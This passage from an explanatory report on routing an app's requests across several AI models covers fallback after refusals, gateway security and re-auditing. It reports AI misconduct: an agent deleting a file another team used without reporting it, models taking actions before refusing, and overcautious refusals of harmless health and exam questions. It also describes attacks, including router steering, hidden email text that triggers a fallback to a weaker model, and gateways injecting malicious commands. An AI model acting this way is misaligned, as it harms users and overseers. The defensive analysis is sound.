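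All of these detection tests used attacks that send easy requests to the expensive model. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether RerouteGuard stops attacks that send harmful requests to the weak model, which matter most for safety. The test attacks also came from the same three methods as the training examples, so attacks from a new method might get through more often.

The shop can reduce the risk without a detector. Shafran and colleagues suggest looking for users whose requests go to the expensive model unusually often, and the shop could do the same for C. It could also stop using C for anything a customer can type into, and keep it for internal jobs such as sorting product descriptions. Or it could replace C with a safer model, cutting the harmful-compliance rate for an attacker who controls the router from 20% to 2%. Replacing C works against every method of steering, including undiscovered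 ones.

### One filter around every model

A developer might reply that the differences between models don't matter if the app has its own safety filter. The filter would check every request before it reaches a model and every answer before it reaches the customer, so the same rules would apply whichever model the router chose.

*RefusalBench* gives this reply some support. It gave 19 models identical prompts about biological research in May 2026, and their refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service, although the uncertainty was large. The same reason was recorded for 99.8% of Anthropic's refusals, which fits a few standard refusals better than case-by-case reasoning by the model. The study therefore attributes the effect to the route a request takes to the model rather than to the model itself. If so, part of what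 makes one provider's model safer than another's might be something an app can add to both.

A shared filter works best when the harm is visible in the text. It can detect a request for a forged receipt, or the forged receipt in an answer, whichever model wrote it. It adds the most protection to open-weight models that come without a filter.

Suppose the filter stops 90% of harmful exchanges from each model. The shop's three rates fall to 0.1%, 0.2% and 2%, and the average falls from 3.2% to 0.32%. But C is still 20 times as likely as A to give a harmful answer. To bring C down to A's new rate of 0.1%, the filter would have to stop 99.5% of C's harmful answers.

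An attacker can also look for requests that the filter doesn't recognise. Whether those succeed depends on which model receives them. If C carries out 20% of these disguised requests and A carries out 1%, the attacker still wants to reach C.

A stricter filter would stop more attacks but would also block more honest customers. If the shop gets 10,000 requests a day, 10 of them harmful, and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of the honest ones, it blocks about 100 honest requests to stop at most 10 harmful ones. *RefusalBench* also found that a high refusal rate is a poor measure of safety. Of the models it tested, Grok 4.20 was the best at distinguishing between prompts of different risk levels, though it wasn't the one that refused most.

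An agent's actions are harder to filter than its writing. In the storage example from Gray Swan's test, the instruction was harmless, and the agent finished without filing a report. A filter that checked only the instruction and the final message would have found nothing wrong. Even to a filter that checked each action in advance, deleting a file would have looked like a normal way to free up space, as the agent had been told to do. To stop the deletion, the filter would have needed the information that another team was using the file.

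Arena found a similar problem with harmful requests. In 29.5% of cases, a model took an action before it refused. A filter that checks only the final answer would classify these cases as correct refusals. The shop's filter therefore also has to check the model's tool calls, so that it can stop a refund before the app pays it.

In Arena's test, models complied in 26.9% of the runs they began by using a tool, but in only 2.1% of those they began with a written reply. Models differ in how they tend to begin, so given the same filtered request, one might start acting while another explained why it wouldn't. The result doesn't prove that making a model write first would make it safer, since models may be more likely to start with text when they are going to refuse anyway.

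Confident guesses also get past a safety filter. A wrong answer such as "You have 90 days to return this" contains nothing dangerous, so the filter can catch the mistake only by comparing the answer with the shop's returns policy. And a filter can't make a model answer an honest question it has refused, so customers would still notice that some models in the pool are more cautious than others.

The filter can also become a common-cause failure. If a disguised request can get past it, the same disguise works for requests to all three models, whereas separate filters from separate providers might not all miss it. If the filter goes down, the shop has to either stop answering customers or let them use all three models, including C, without it.

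## What happens when one model refuses and another is asked?

If model A refuses a request, the app can show the customer the refusal, pass the request to staff, or ask another model. Many apps have a list of backup models for outages, and some software uses the same list after a refusal. If A won't help a customer forge a receipt, the app may ask another model, even though the customer has done nothing to get around A.

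### When a refusal counts as an error

OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* describes how a request that one model refuses can go to another. A developer lists models in order of priority, and if the first returns an error, OpenRouter sends the request to the next. By default any error can trigger the switch, including downtime, a rate limit (too many requests in a short time), a request too long for the model, and a moderation flag. In the page's code example, the first model is the latest Claude Sonnet and the backup is MythoMax, a small open-weight model.

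The request in that example is a harmless question about the meaning of life. But a table in OpenRouter's reliability guide lists "try an unfiltered model" as the remedy for a moderation refusal. That advice is suitable only when the refusal is mistaken.

OpenRouter switches models only if the developer has supplied a list of models, and its response includes the name of the one that answered. A developer who wrote the list to handle outages may not realise that OpenRouter also uses it when a model refuses.

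Whether a refusal triggers the switch can depend on how it reaches the gateway:

- **As an error:** a filter stops the request and returns an error code.
- **As a marked reply:** the service returns a normal, successful reply with a marker for refusal. Claude models with safety classifiers do this, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.
- **As ordinary text:** the model writes something like "I can't help with that."

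OpenRouter switches to another model only after a failure that it classifies as an error, so a refusal written as ordinary text doesn't trigger the switch. To find out whether a refusal marked as one does, the shop should send a request that A refuses and check which model answers.

An app's harmful-compliance rate depends heavily on what triggers the switch to a second model. Suppose the shop's list has A first and C second, with the harmful-compliance rates used earlier, 1% for A and 20% for C. If the app uses C only when A is down, 0.5% of the time, its overall rate is 0.995 × 1% + 0.005 × 20% = 1.1%. If it asks C every time A refuses, the rate is 1% + 0.99 × 20% = 20.8%, assuming C is as likely to comply with the requests A refuses as with other harmful ones.

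### Falling back to a less capable model

Anthropic also retries refused requests, but under much tighter rules. Claude Fable 5 has safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon. When the biology classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology and so would give an attacker less help.

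The backup model depends on the subject of the request. Biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5, while requests about offensive hacking techniques go to the older Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. Attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning are not sent to a backup. Opus keeps its own safeguards, so it may refuse as well. In Anthropic's own apps, users see a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered, and they can turn switching off.

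Developers who use the API have to turn this feature on, and they can choose only backup models that Anthropic permits. Only a refusal by a safety classifier triggers the switch to a backup. If Fable is overloaded or down, the app gets an error and has to handle it separately. If the backup is overloaded, the refusal stands.

Anthropic's API and OpenRouter both accept a setting called "fallbacks", but OpenRouter's version also responds to outages and rate limits. Moving an app from Anthropic's API to OpenRouter could therefore change when the app switches models, even if the developer leaves that part of the code unchanged.

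Falling back to a less capable model works when the danger comes from what the first model can do. It doesn't help the shop with forged receipts, because a weak model can forge one too. Another provider's best model might know as much biology as Fable 5, so sending it the requests that Fable's classifiers block could defeat the purpose of blocking them.

#### Visible and hidden switches

Anthropic at first planned not to tell users when it limited Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about developing advanced language models, according to the model's documentation. After what the programmer Simon Willison called "a huge outcry", Anthropic apologised and said these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those about biology and hacking.

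A switch between models can be easy to miss even when it is recorded. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event instead of in the answer. People testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which answers came from Opus.

*Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents on 89 tasks under three sets of security restrictions. Anthropic's fallback was turned on, so the study's scores for Fable 5 partly measure Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 answered 29.9% of all requests sent to Fable 5. It took some part in 27.6% of the 801 trials and handled 12.9% of them entirely.

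The fallback didn't work for every task. In one task about assembling a protein, Opus 4.8 was already answering all the requests, and it refused too. Every Claude model in the study refused that task, so switching among them could not have completed it.

### Harmless questions that models refuse

The best argument for asking a second model is that many refusals are mistakes. Anthropic released Fable 5 with safeguards that were "deliberately conservative" and sometimes blocked harmless technical work, according to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026).

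For *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (2026), Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues entered 500 common health questions into Claude's website in the few days before Fable 5's suspension in June. The safeguards sent 48.6% of the questions to Opus 4.8 before Fable wrote anything, and stopped Fable partway through answering another 4.2%. Fable was allowed to answer "Can high blood pressure cause blue lips?", but the safeguards sent the same question about low blood pressure to Opus.

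The researchers also put the questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which declined 19% of them.

| | Gemini answered | Gemini declined |
|---|---|---|
| Fable's safeguards sent the question to Opus | 218 | 25 |
| Fable began its own answer | 187 | 70 |

Only 25 of the 500 questions were a problem for both systems. If their decisions had been independent, there would have been about 46 (500 × 0.486 × 0.19). The two systems mostly had problems with different questions, although models from different providers often make the same mistakes. A second provider could therefore have answered most of the questions that Fable's safeguards blocked. Adiniaev and colleagues didn't check whether each question was harmless, or whether Opus went on to answer it.

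In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested Fable 5 through the API, and no fallback took place. Fable 5 refused 99.4% of cases on a rare disease diagnosis test. It also refused 17.4% of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, while GPT-5 and two older Claude models refused almost none.

Fable 5 missed 258 exam questions, refusing 222 and answering 36 wrongly. All three other models answered 215 of those 258 correctly. At least 179 of the 215 were questions Fable 5 had refused, since it answered only 36 wrongly. Passing the refused questions to any one of the three would therefore have raised its score from 79.7% to at least 93.8%.

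Anthropic has since corrected many of these refusals. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. In August 2026, it released a retrained classifier with more detailed exceptions for harmless requests, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. If the same cut applied to Adiniaev's questions, about 7% would still go to Opus. The classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless because Anthropic deliberately keeps a safety margin.

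Fable 5 still does not answer professional researchers' questions on many biology topics. Instead of looking for a more permissive provider, they can turn to Anthropic's programmes that loosen some models' safeguards for verified users. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes one programme for life-science organisations and another for people who do legitimate security work.

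### What the shop gains and loses by retrying

The shop gets 10,000 requests a day, 10 of them harmful. Suppose, as before, that A wrongly refuses 3% of honest requests, B 2% and C 1%. A then refuses about 300 honest requests and almost all of the 10 harmful ones, so about 97% of its refusals are mistakes. The table shows what happens if the models decide independently.

| After A refuses | Honest requests rescued per day | Harmful answers per day, including A's own |
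|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0.1 |
| Ask B | 294 | 0.3 |
| Ask C | 297 | 2.1 |

Asking B helps nearly all the honest customers A refused. Asking C instead helps three more of them a day but produces almost two more harmful answers. In practice, B is probably more likely than usual to refuse requests that A has refused, so it would help fewer than 294. The shop can measure the real number by sending B the requests A has refused in the past, if its privacy rules allow that.

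How much harm is acceptable depends on what the requests are about. The shop might tolerate one extra forged receipt every five days to help 294 honest customers a day. A laboratory's AI assistant for questions about dangerous viruses can't make the same trade, because a single harmful answer could do far more harm than all the mistaken refusals.

#### Asking the same model again

Repeating a request can get a different result even from the same model. In *Permission Denied*, OpenAI's checks stopped some attempts at a task and let identical attempts continue. The checks flagged GPT-5.6 Sol for possible cybersecurity risk in 43 of 801 trials, but 25 of those ran to completion after OpenAI's coding software reconnected and tried again.

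Those were legitimate test tasks, so the retries corrected mistakes. But when a request is harmful, retries can weaken the filter. If a filter catches a harmful request 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, a customer who tries three times gets past it 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³). An app that automatically makes up to three attempts gives every customer the same chance.

#### Causing a refusal on purpose

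An attacker can also trigger a refusal on purpose to make the app switch models. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a customer could send the shop an email with hidden text that makes A refuse. If the app then moves the conversation to C, the attacker is dealing with a model that may be easier to trick into issuing a refund.

The app may stay with C for later messages, because the text that caused the refusal is still in the conversation and would probably cause another. Anthropic's API can keep a conversation on the backup model for about an hour. This is reasonable if the backup is as safe as the first model for the work it takes over, but it gives an attacker more time with a less safe one.

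### A separate rule for each type of error

Some agent software doesn't ask another model after a refusal. According to Nous Research's *Fallback Providers*, Hermes Agent switches to a backup after rate limits, server errors and failed logins. But when a model refuses, Hermes shows the user the refusal and any reason the provider gave.

OpenClaw, another agent program, can send a refused request to one designated model, provided this wouldn't repeat an action the agent has already taken. If that model fails before doing any work, OpenClaw keeps the original refusal "instead of trying unrelated configured fallbacks".

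Developers can also write their own rules. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes a gateway with separate backup lists for content-policy errors, length errors and everything else. The shop could use these lists for a policy like this one:

| Problem | What the app does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outage | Tries A once more, then a second host for A, then B | A returns a server error during a question about a delivery, and B answers it |
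| Rate limit | Waits if the delay is short, otherwise treats it as an outage | The provider gives a 10-second wait, so the app waits and asks A again |
| Length limit | Shortens the request, or uses a model that accepts longer ones and has passed the same safety tests | A customer pastes in a year of emails, and the app sends A only the recent ones |
| Refusal | Asks one model approved for this purpose, then stops | B answers a question about a kettle burn that A refused, but both refuse to write a fake receipt |

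The backup model for requests that exceed the length limit needs to be safe, because customers control how much they write. If C accepts longer requests than A, anyone can reach C by pasting in enough text.

When a model refuses, the app can use the provider's stated reason, if there is one, to decide whether to try another model. Anthropic labels many refusals with a category, such as "bio" or "cyber". It charges for refusals in biology, advanced AI development and reasoning extraction even if the model wrote nothing, partly because it finds few mistaken refusals in those categories, but it doesn't charge for cybersecurity refusals that arrive before any output. A retry is therefore easier to justify after a cybersecurity refusal than after a biology one, though the backup model still has to be safe for the subject.

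Turning off retries may not be enough to stop a refused request from reaching another model. Infosys' *Load Balancing Fallback* gives an example policy that retries timeouts three times and content-policy violations zero times. But in LiteLLM, switching to another group of models is separate from retrying, and setting retries to zero doesn't turn it off. If a request is too long for the model and length errors have no backup list of their own, LiteLLM can use the general one. The shop should test whether LiteLLM also uses the general list for refused requests.

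The shop also has to count refusals separately from outages. A Claude refusal arrives as a successful reply, so a monitor that checks only for errors will miss it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* describes a similar problem in model testing, where a refused task typically scores zero, the same as one the model tried and failed. The institute's software can record which model produced each answer. The shop's logs should record that too, along with which model refused.

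### Users who combine models

People can take a refused request to another provider without any help from an app. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that people can also misuse several models together even if each one is safe by itself. They concluded that testing models one at a time is not enough. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues similarly found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025) that misuse spread over many requests can escape checks on individual requests, and that tracking what a user does over time was a more promising defence.

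The shop can't stop customers from opening accounts with several providers, so its own fallback gives a determined person little extra help. But an app that automatically sends every refused request to another model does this for everyone, including people who would have given up after the first refusal. The shop's assistant can also take actions that an outside chatbot can't, such as accepting a fake receipt written elsewhere and paying the refund.

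Using several providers also makes it harder for any one of them to notice misuse. If model A refuses five requests from a customer and the app sends each one to model B, B's provider sees five requests and none of the refusals. It may also be unable to tell which customer wrote each message, because they all come from the shop's account. The shop has the full history, so it is best placed to track what each customer does.

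For example, after A refuses a customer twice in one conversation, the app could stop asking B and pass the case to staff. If A wrongly refuses 3% of honest requests at random, an honest customer who sends five messages would reach that limit less than 1% of the time. But mistaken refusals aren't random. Someone asking about a burn from a kettle may get several in a row, so the case should go to a person instead of ending with a blocked account.

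## What can go wrong in the gateway between an app and its models?

If the shop reaches its models through a gateway, whoever runs the gateway can read the full history of each customer's requests, just as the shop can. The shop finds out at once when a gateway goes down, but it may never find out that a gateway is copying messages, changing a model's answers or using a cheaper model than the one the shop pays for.

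### What a gateway can read and change

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a gateway handles a request. The app sends the request with a key, which works like a password. The gateway checks the key, picks an account with the right provider, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. It passes back the reply and records the usage for billing. During this process, it holds the whole exchange in readable form, including the customer's message, the order record and any command to issue a refund.

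Some gateways use their own accounts with providers. Others use keys the shop supplies, so they may hold one for every provider the shop uses.

Encryption doesn't protect requests and replies from the gateway itself. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the app has an encrypted connection to the gateway, which has a separate one to the provider. The gateway decrypts each request to work out where to send it. Encryption also assures an app that connects directly to Anthropic that the reply came from Anthropic, whereas an app that uses a gateway knows only that the reply came from the gateway.

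Tampering with a model's reply matters most when the reply contains a command. Suppose the model issues a command to refund $40, and someone who controls the gateway changes it to $400. The altered command has the correct format, so the app can't tell that the model didn't write it.

A request may also pass through several gateways, because resellers can buy access from one another. The app's developer usually chooses only the first and can't see the others, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. Any gateway in the chain can read or change the traffic.

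### Dishonest gateways

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested whether gateways were already doing this. They bought access to 28 paid gateways from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. They checked whether the gateways altered the commands models sent back. They also sent bait through them, including Amazon cloud credentials and the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, and watched whether anyone used it.

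| What the researchers found | Number of gateways |
|---|---|
| Malicious code added to commands | 1 of 28 paid, 8 of 400 free |
| Tricks to avoid detection | 2 |
| Use of the planted Amazon credentials | 17 |
| Money taken from the planted wallet | 1 |

Help Net Security reports that one gateway began altering commands only after 50 requests, and another did so only when an agent was running commands without asking its user for approval.

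Fewer than 7% of the 428 gateways did any of these things, even if none did more than one. But the test could have missed some. A gateway that waited for 500 requests before misbehaving would pass a shorter test, and one that only copied customers' addresses would leave no trace in its replies. The results also don't show whether paid gateways are safer. The rate was one in 28 (3.6%) for paid gateways and 2% for free ones, but with so few paid gateways, their true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

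Liu and colleagues also showed how traffic from an honest gateway can reach people who shouldn't have access to it. They deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in places where people share access, and strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens (pieces of text) with GPT-5.4. They also set up poorly secured gateways as decoys, which other people connected to their own services. About 2 billion tokens passed through the decoys, along with 99 credentials from 440 coding sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval. The users may not have known that a stranger's computer was handling their work.

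We can infer little from these findings about how often large commercial gateways cheat. An anonymous seller of cheap access can reopen under another name if a customer catches it cheating, while OpenRouter has known owners and would lose far more if it were caught. But OpenRouter's customers still depend on its honesty and security, because it can read and change their traffic just as a small reseller can.

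### An honest gateway that attackers breach

Companies can run LiteLLM's open-source gateway on their own computers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Both contained code that stole passwords and keys.

The attackers got in through Trivy, a program LiteLLM used to scan its software for weaknesses. Attackers had released a tampered version of Trivy five days earlier. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* explains that LiteLLM hadn't specified which version of Trivy to use, so its systems ran the tampered one, which stole the credential LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a wider campaign against software developers' tools.

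With that credential, the attackers could publish to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's public source code. Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing library, points out in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* that anyone who inspected the source would have found nothing wrong.

The malicious code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, server login keys and the settings where programs often store their keys for model providers. It then sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In version 1.82.8, the code ran whenever Python started, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM.

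LiteLLM says the two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure fits the other evidence better. PyPI received the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and people downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. At LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, counting every version, there would be only about 68,000 installations in 40 minutes and about 258,000 in 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations automatically take the newest version, which would be between 103,000 and 129,000 of those 258,000.

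It could have lasted much longer. Mozilla.ai reports that people discovered the attack only because a bug in the malicious code crashed a machine.

The number of victims is less certain, because one company may download the same package hundreds of times a day, and many of its machines may share one downloaded copy. In August 2026 the security company Corgea (2026) reported an estimate of about 434,000 exposed build pipelines, the automated systems that assemble and test software, at more than 2,500 organisations. PyPI counted fewer downloads than that, so some pipelines must have shared copies, or the estimate includes some that never installed a malicious version.

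The attack didn't affect customers who paid LiteLLM to run the gateway for them or used its official Docker image, a ready-made installation that fixed the version of each component. If the shop had installed the newest version from PyPI on its own computers that morning, the attackers could have stolen its keys.

Researchers have since found other weaknesses in LiteLLM. An October 2026 update to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* covers eleven security advisories. One describes a flaw that let any logged-in user make the gateway send out its keys for model providers. If a company gave all its staff access to the gateway, any of them could have exposed those keys.

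The shop can reduce the risk of a dishonest gateway by choosing a company with known owners and a reputation to protect. That wouldn't have helped in March, when the victims used well-known software from an honest developer. To reduce the damage from a breach, the shop has to limit what the gateway holds and what a thief could do with it.

### When a gateway uses a different model

A gateway or reseller can also cheat its customers by charging for one model and using a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 where the provider doesn't sell them and don't disclose how they get access. The researchers identified 17 such services that 187 academic papers had used. In late 2025, they tested eight models on each of three services.

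Researchers used a fingerprinting method, in which they asked each model probing questions and compared its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. In tests with known answers, the method wrongly flagged 3% of the services that used the advertised model and missed 5% of those that didn't, so few of the 11 are likely to be false alarms.

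However, only six of the 11 matched a clearly weaker model. On two services, the supposed GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Of the other five, four matched a larger or newer model from the same company as the advertised model, and one matched an older version of the advertised model.

The right model can also perform badly through a gateway. All three services passed the fingerprint test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through them, compared with 84% through Google's own service. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have reduced how much reasoning the model did, to save money. Higher prices didn't seem to bring better quality, although 24 cases are too few to rule out a modest link.

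The study excluded OpenRouter and other gateways that disclose where they send requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, provides some evidence about OpenRouter. It tests whether a host secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. The tester runs its own copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. Honest hosts use different settings, which can make all their replies look slightly unusual, so the test adjusts for this and then counts the replies that still stand out.

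TokenRhythm tried the test on 26 OpenRouter services that appeared honest from their documentation and behaviour. The test flagged each of them at most 6.9% of the time. Their honesty was assumed, so this result doesn't prove it. But if one had been replacing a tenth of its replies with those of a very different model, the test would probably have flagged it much more often.

Substituting another model for a small share of replies is harder to detect when the two models are similar. TokenRhythm replaced 10% of replies in 16 combinations of models and request types. With 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the combinations. In another, the substitute was the previous version of the same model, and the test never detected it, even with 400 requests.

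Repeating the test catches more dishonest hosts but also produces more false alarms. Suppose one test has a 33% chance of catching a dishonest host and a 3.5% chance of flagging an honest one. If the shop runs four independent tests and acts on any alarm, it catches a dishonest host 80% of the time (1 − 0.67⁴) but wrongly accuses an honest one 13% of the time (1 − 0.965⁴). One test cost less than 16 cents, but the shop would need its own copy of the model, so the test works for open-weight models but not for Claude or GPT.

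If a gateway fails a test of which model it is serving, that doesn't prove fraud. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) describe a test that prompts models for random numbers or strings, because each model tends to produce different ones. When they compared services that offered the same model, they found differences in 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to numerical precision and software rather than to a substitute model.

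Dishonest sellers can also train a cheaper model to pass as a more expensive one in these tests. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) showed that this worked against four fingerprinting methods. A gateway can cheat without changing the model, too. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) lists cutting long requests short and charging for text the model never processed.

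### Defences available today

The shop can avoid a gateway by connecting directly to each provider. It then has to write its own code for switching between them, which is manageable with two providers but a lot of work with ten.

The shop can also run the gateway software itself, so that no outside operator can read or change its traffic, but it then has to keep the software secure. PyPI recommends locking each package to an exact version and waiting a few days before installing new releases. A three-day wait would have avoided the malicious versions of LiteLLM, which PyPI blocked within hours. The wait would also delay fixes for flaws like those found later, so PyPI advises having a way to get security fixes sooner.

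Separate keys limit the damage from a theft. The shop could give its assistant one key with a low spending limit and use another for internal work. The keys also have to be stored on different machines. The malicious code in LiteLLM collected whatever it could find, so ten keys on one machine would have been no safer than one. The credentials for the shop's payment system shouldn't be on the gateway's machine.

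The app can also check commands before acting on them, but checks that look for suspicious commands miss many. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested four coding agents with a gateway that added malicious commands to replies. Without extra protection, the agents stopped none of the attacks. A list of permitted commands and a second AI model that reviewed replies each helped only partly. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that Liu and colleagues' filter for unusual commands caught 89% of simple attacks but only about half of those designed to avoid it.

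A refund is easier to check than code. The shop's app can reject a second refund for the same order, limit each refund to the price paid, and send it only to the card the customer used. Someone who controls the gateway could still cause a refund the customer isn't owed, but couldn't send the money to their own card or refund $400 on a $40 order. These rules work whether the bad command comes from the gateway, the model or a customer who has fooled the model.

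### Signed answers and sealed gateways

The app could detect any change to a command if the provider digitally signed it. A digital signature is a code that only the provider can produce and anyone can check. If the gateway changed $40 to $400, the signature would no longer match, and the app would reject the command.

Luo and colleagues built a prototype that signs only the commands in a reply, because honest gateways often reformat the rest. In their tests, it rejected every altered command and no genuine ones, and it slowed replies by only 0.0167%. It also rejects replies that lack an expected signature, so a gateway can't bypass the check by removing the signature.

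A signature doesn't show that the gateway followed its own rules when it chose a model. *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines signatures with a mathematical proof that the gateway picked a permitted model and added only approved text to the request. The proof keeps the gateway's selection data private. An independent auditor must first approve the gateway's rules. Checking each choice added about 4 seconds per reply, and checking only the first choice in a conversation added about 0.1 seconds.

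Both systems assume the company signing the reply is honest. A signature from Anthropic would show that a reseller hadn't replaced Claude with another model. But a dishonest host of an open-weight model could run a cheaper model and sign its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* therefore proposes running models in trusted execution environments, protected areas of a computer's hardware that can prove which software is running inside them. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* applies the same idea to the gateway, so that its operator can't secretly read or change traffic.

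These systems need cooperation from providers, hosts or gateways, which have to do extra work mainly for the app's benefit. In April 2026 Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its replies. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, tries to solve this by introducing protections in stages, each meant to benefit its adopters immediately, even if the rest of the industry hasn't adopted it. The researchers built a working prototype that is compatible with LiteLLM and improves users' privacy with a slowdown they consider acceptable.

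| Defence | What it mainly prevents | What remains | Available today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connections | An intermediary reading or changing traffic | Faults and breaches at each provider | Yes |
| Self-hosted gateway | An outside operator reading or changing traffic | Weaknesses in the software | Yes |
| Separate keys with narrow rights | One theft exposing every account | Theft of the messages themselves | Yes |
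| Limits on refunds | Large or repeated losses | Small refunds that no one is owed | Yes |
| Signed answers | Undetected changes to commands | A gateway that reads messages | Prototypes |
| Trusted hardware | Secret reading or substitution by an operator | Flaws in the hardware or approved software | Research systems; not standard among gateways |

### Multi-homing or a shared gateway?

The problems described here come mainly from sharing one gateway. An app that uses only Claude has most of them if it goes through a reseller, and an app that uses six providers avoids most of them by connecting to each one directly. Multi-homing does make a gateway more tempting, because the gateway saves more work when there are several providers.

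Suppose provider A handles 90% of the shop's requests and provider B handles 10%. If the shop connects to each provider directly, a breach at B exposes 10% of the messages. If it connects to both through a gateway, a breach at the gateway exposes all the messages and possibly the keys for both providers.

Connecting directly to another provider still adds some risk, because that company reads part of the traffic and the shop has another key to protect. The shop may also install another software package that attackers could tamper with, and one malicious package can steal every secret on the machine. But a shared gateway puts every provider's traffic at risk at once, while each new direct provider adds only its own risk.

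Splitting traffic between two gateways only partly solves the problem. If each gateway has a 1% chance of a breach each year and carries half the messages, the shop would still expose 1% of its messages a year on average, the same as with one gateway. The chance of both gateways being breached in the same year is only 0.01% if the breaches are independent, but they wouldn't be independent if both gateways ran the same version of LiteLLM.

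## Why does a safety audit of one model not cover the next?

Once the shop has a gateway, it can replace model A with model B by changing one setting. A safety audit is a documented test of whether an app, in a stated configuration, stays within set limits on harm. The shop's audit tested the app with A, so it doesn't show whether B will pay out on a fake receipt. Finding out can take far more work than changing the setting.

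### Integration and assurance

Switching models takes two kinds of work. Integration means connecting the new model and getting the app to run on it. Assurance means showing that the app is safe in its new configuration. Gateways reduce the integration work, but they don't test how B handles the shop's refunds, so the assurance work stays the same.

Suppose a switch to B would save the shop $50,000, integration costs $2,000 and an audit costs $80,000:

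- without an audit, the shop gains 50,000 − 2,000 = $48,000
- with an audit, it loses 2,000 + 80,000 − 50,000 = $32,000

The switch pays for itself only if the shop skips the audit. The same is true of any saving between $2,000, the cost of integration alone, and $82,000, the cost of integration plus the audit. A cheaper audit would narrow this range, but cheaper integration would lower both ends of it equally. The table compares the gateway with a direct connection that costs $30,000 to build.

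| Saving from the switch | Direct connection | Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | Doesn't pay | Pays only without an audit |
| $50,000 | Pays only without an audit | Pays only without an audit |
| $90,000 | Pays only without an audit | Pays even with an audit |
| $120,000 | Pays even with an audit | Pays even with an audit |

The gateway makes it affordable to switch models and audit the new one when the saving is $90,000, but it also makes switching without an audit worthwhile when the saving is only $10,000. Small savings are probably more common than large ones, and even a company that can afford the audit keeps an extra $80,000 by skipping it.

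As in the earlier example of leaked addresses, customers bear much of the risk. Say there is a 10% chance that B has a serious fault, which would cost the shop $200,000 in compensation and its customers another $800,000. The shop's expected loss is $20,000, so it still expects to gain $28,000 from an unaudited switch, while its customers' expected loss is $80,000.

If the $50,000 saving recurred every year, it would cover the audit and integration in about 20 months. The audit may not stay valid that long, because providers keep releasing new models. Costa cites a survey in which 11% of enterprise teams had changed provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. An upgrade also needs assurance, but this need is easier to overlook because the contract and connection stay the same.

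### What an audit is tied to

A model's behaviour depends on what surrounds it. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, sorts the changes that can alter a system's risks into changes to the model, the system around it, the safeguards and the human oversight. In the shop's case, any of these could make an old audit unreliable:

| Part of the configuration | Example of a change |
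|---|---|
| Model version | The provider replaces the model with a newer release |
| System prompt (the app's standing instructions) | The shop adds "Do everything you can to keep the customer" |
| Tools | The assistant can now issue refunds itself |
| Filters | The provider retrains its safety classifier |
| Settings | The shop limits the model's reasoning to save money |
| Human oversight | Staff stop reviewing refunds under $100 |

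The shop doesn't control all of these. For example, when Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, apps using the model got a different filter without changing anything themselves.

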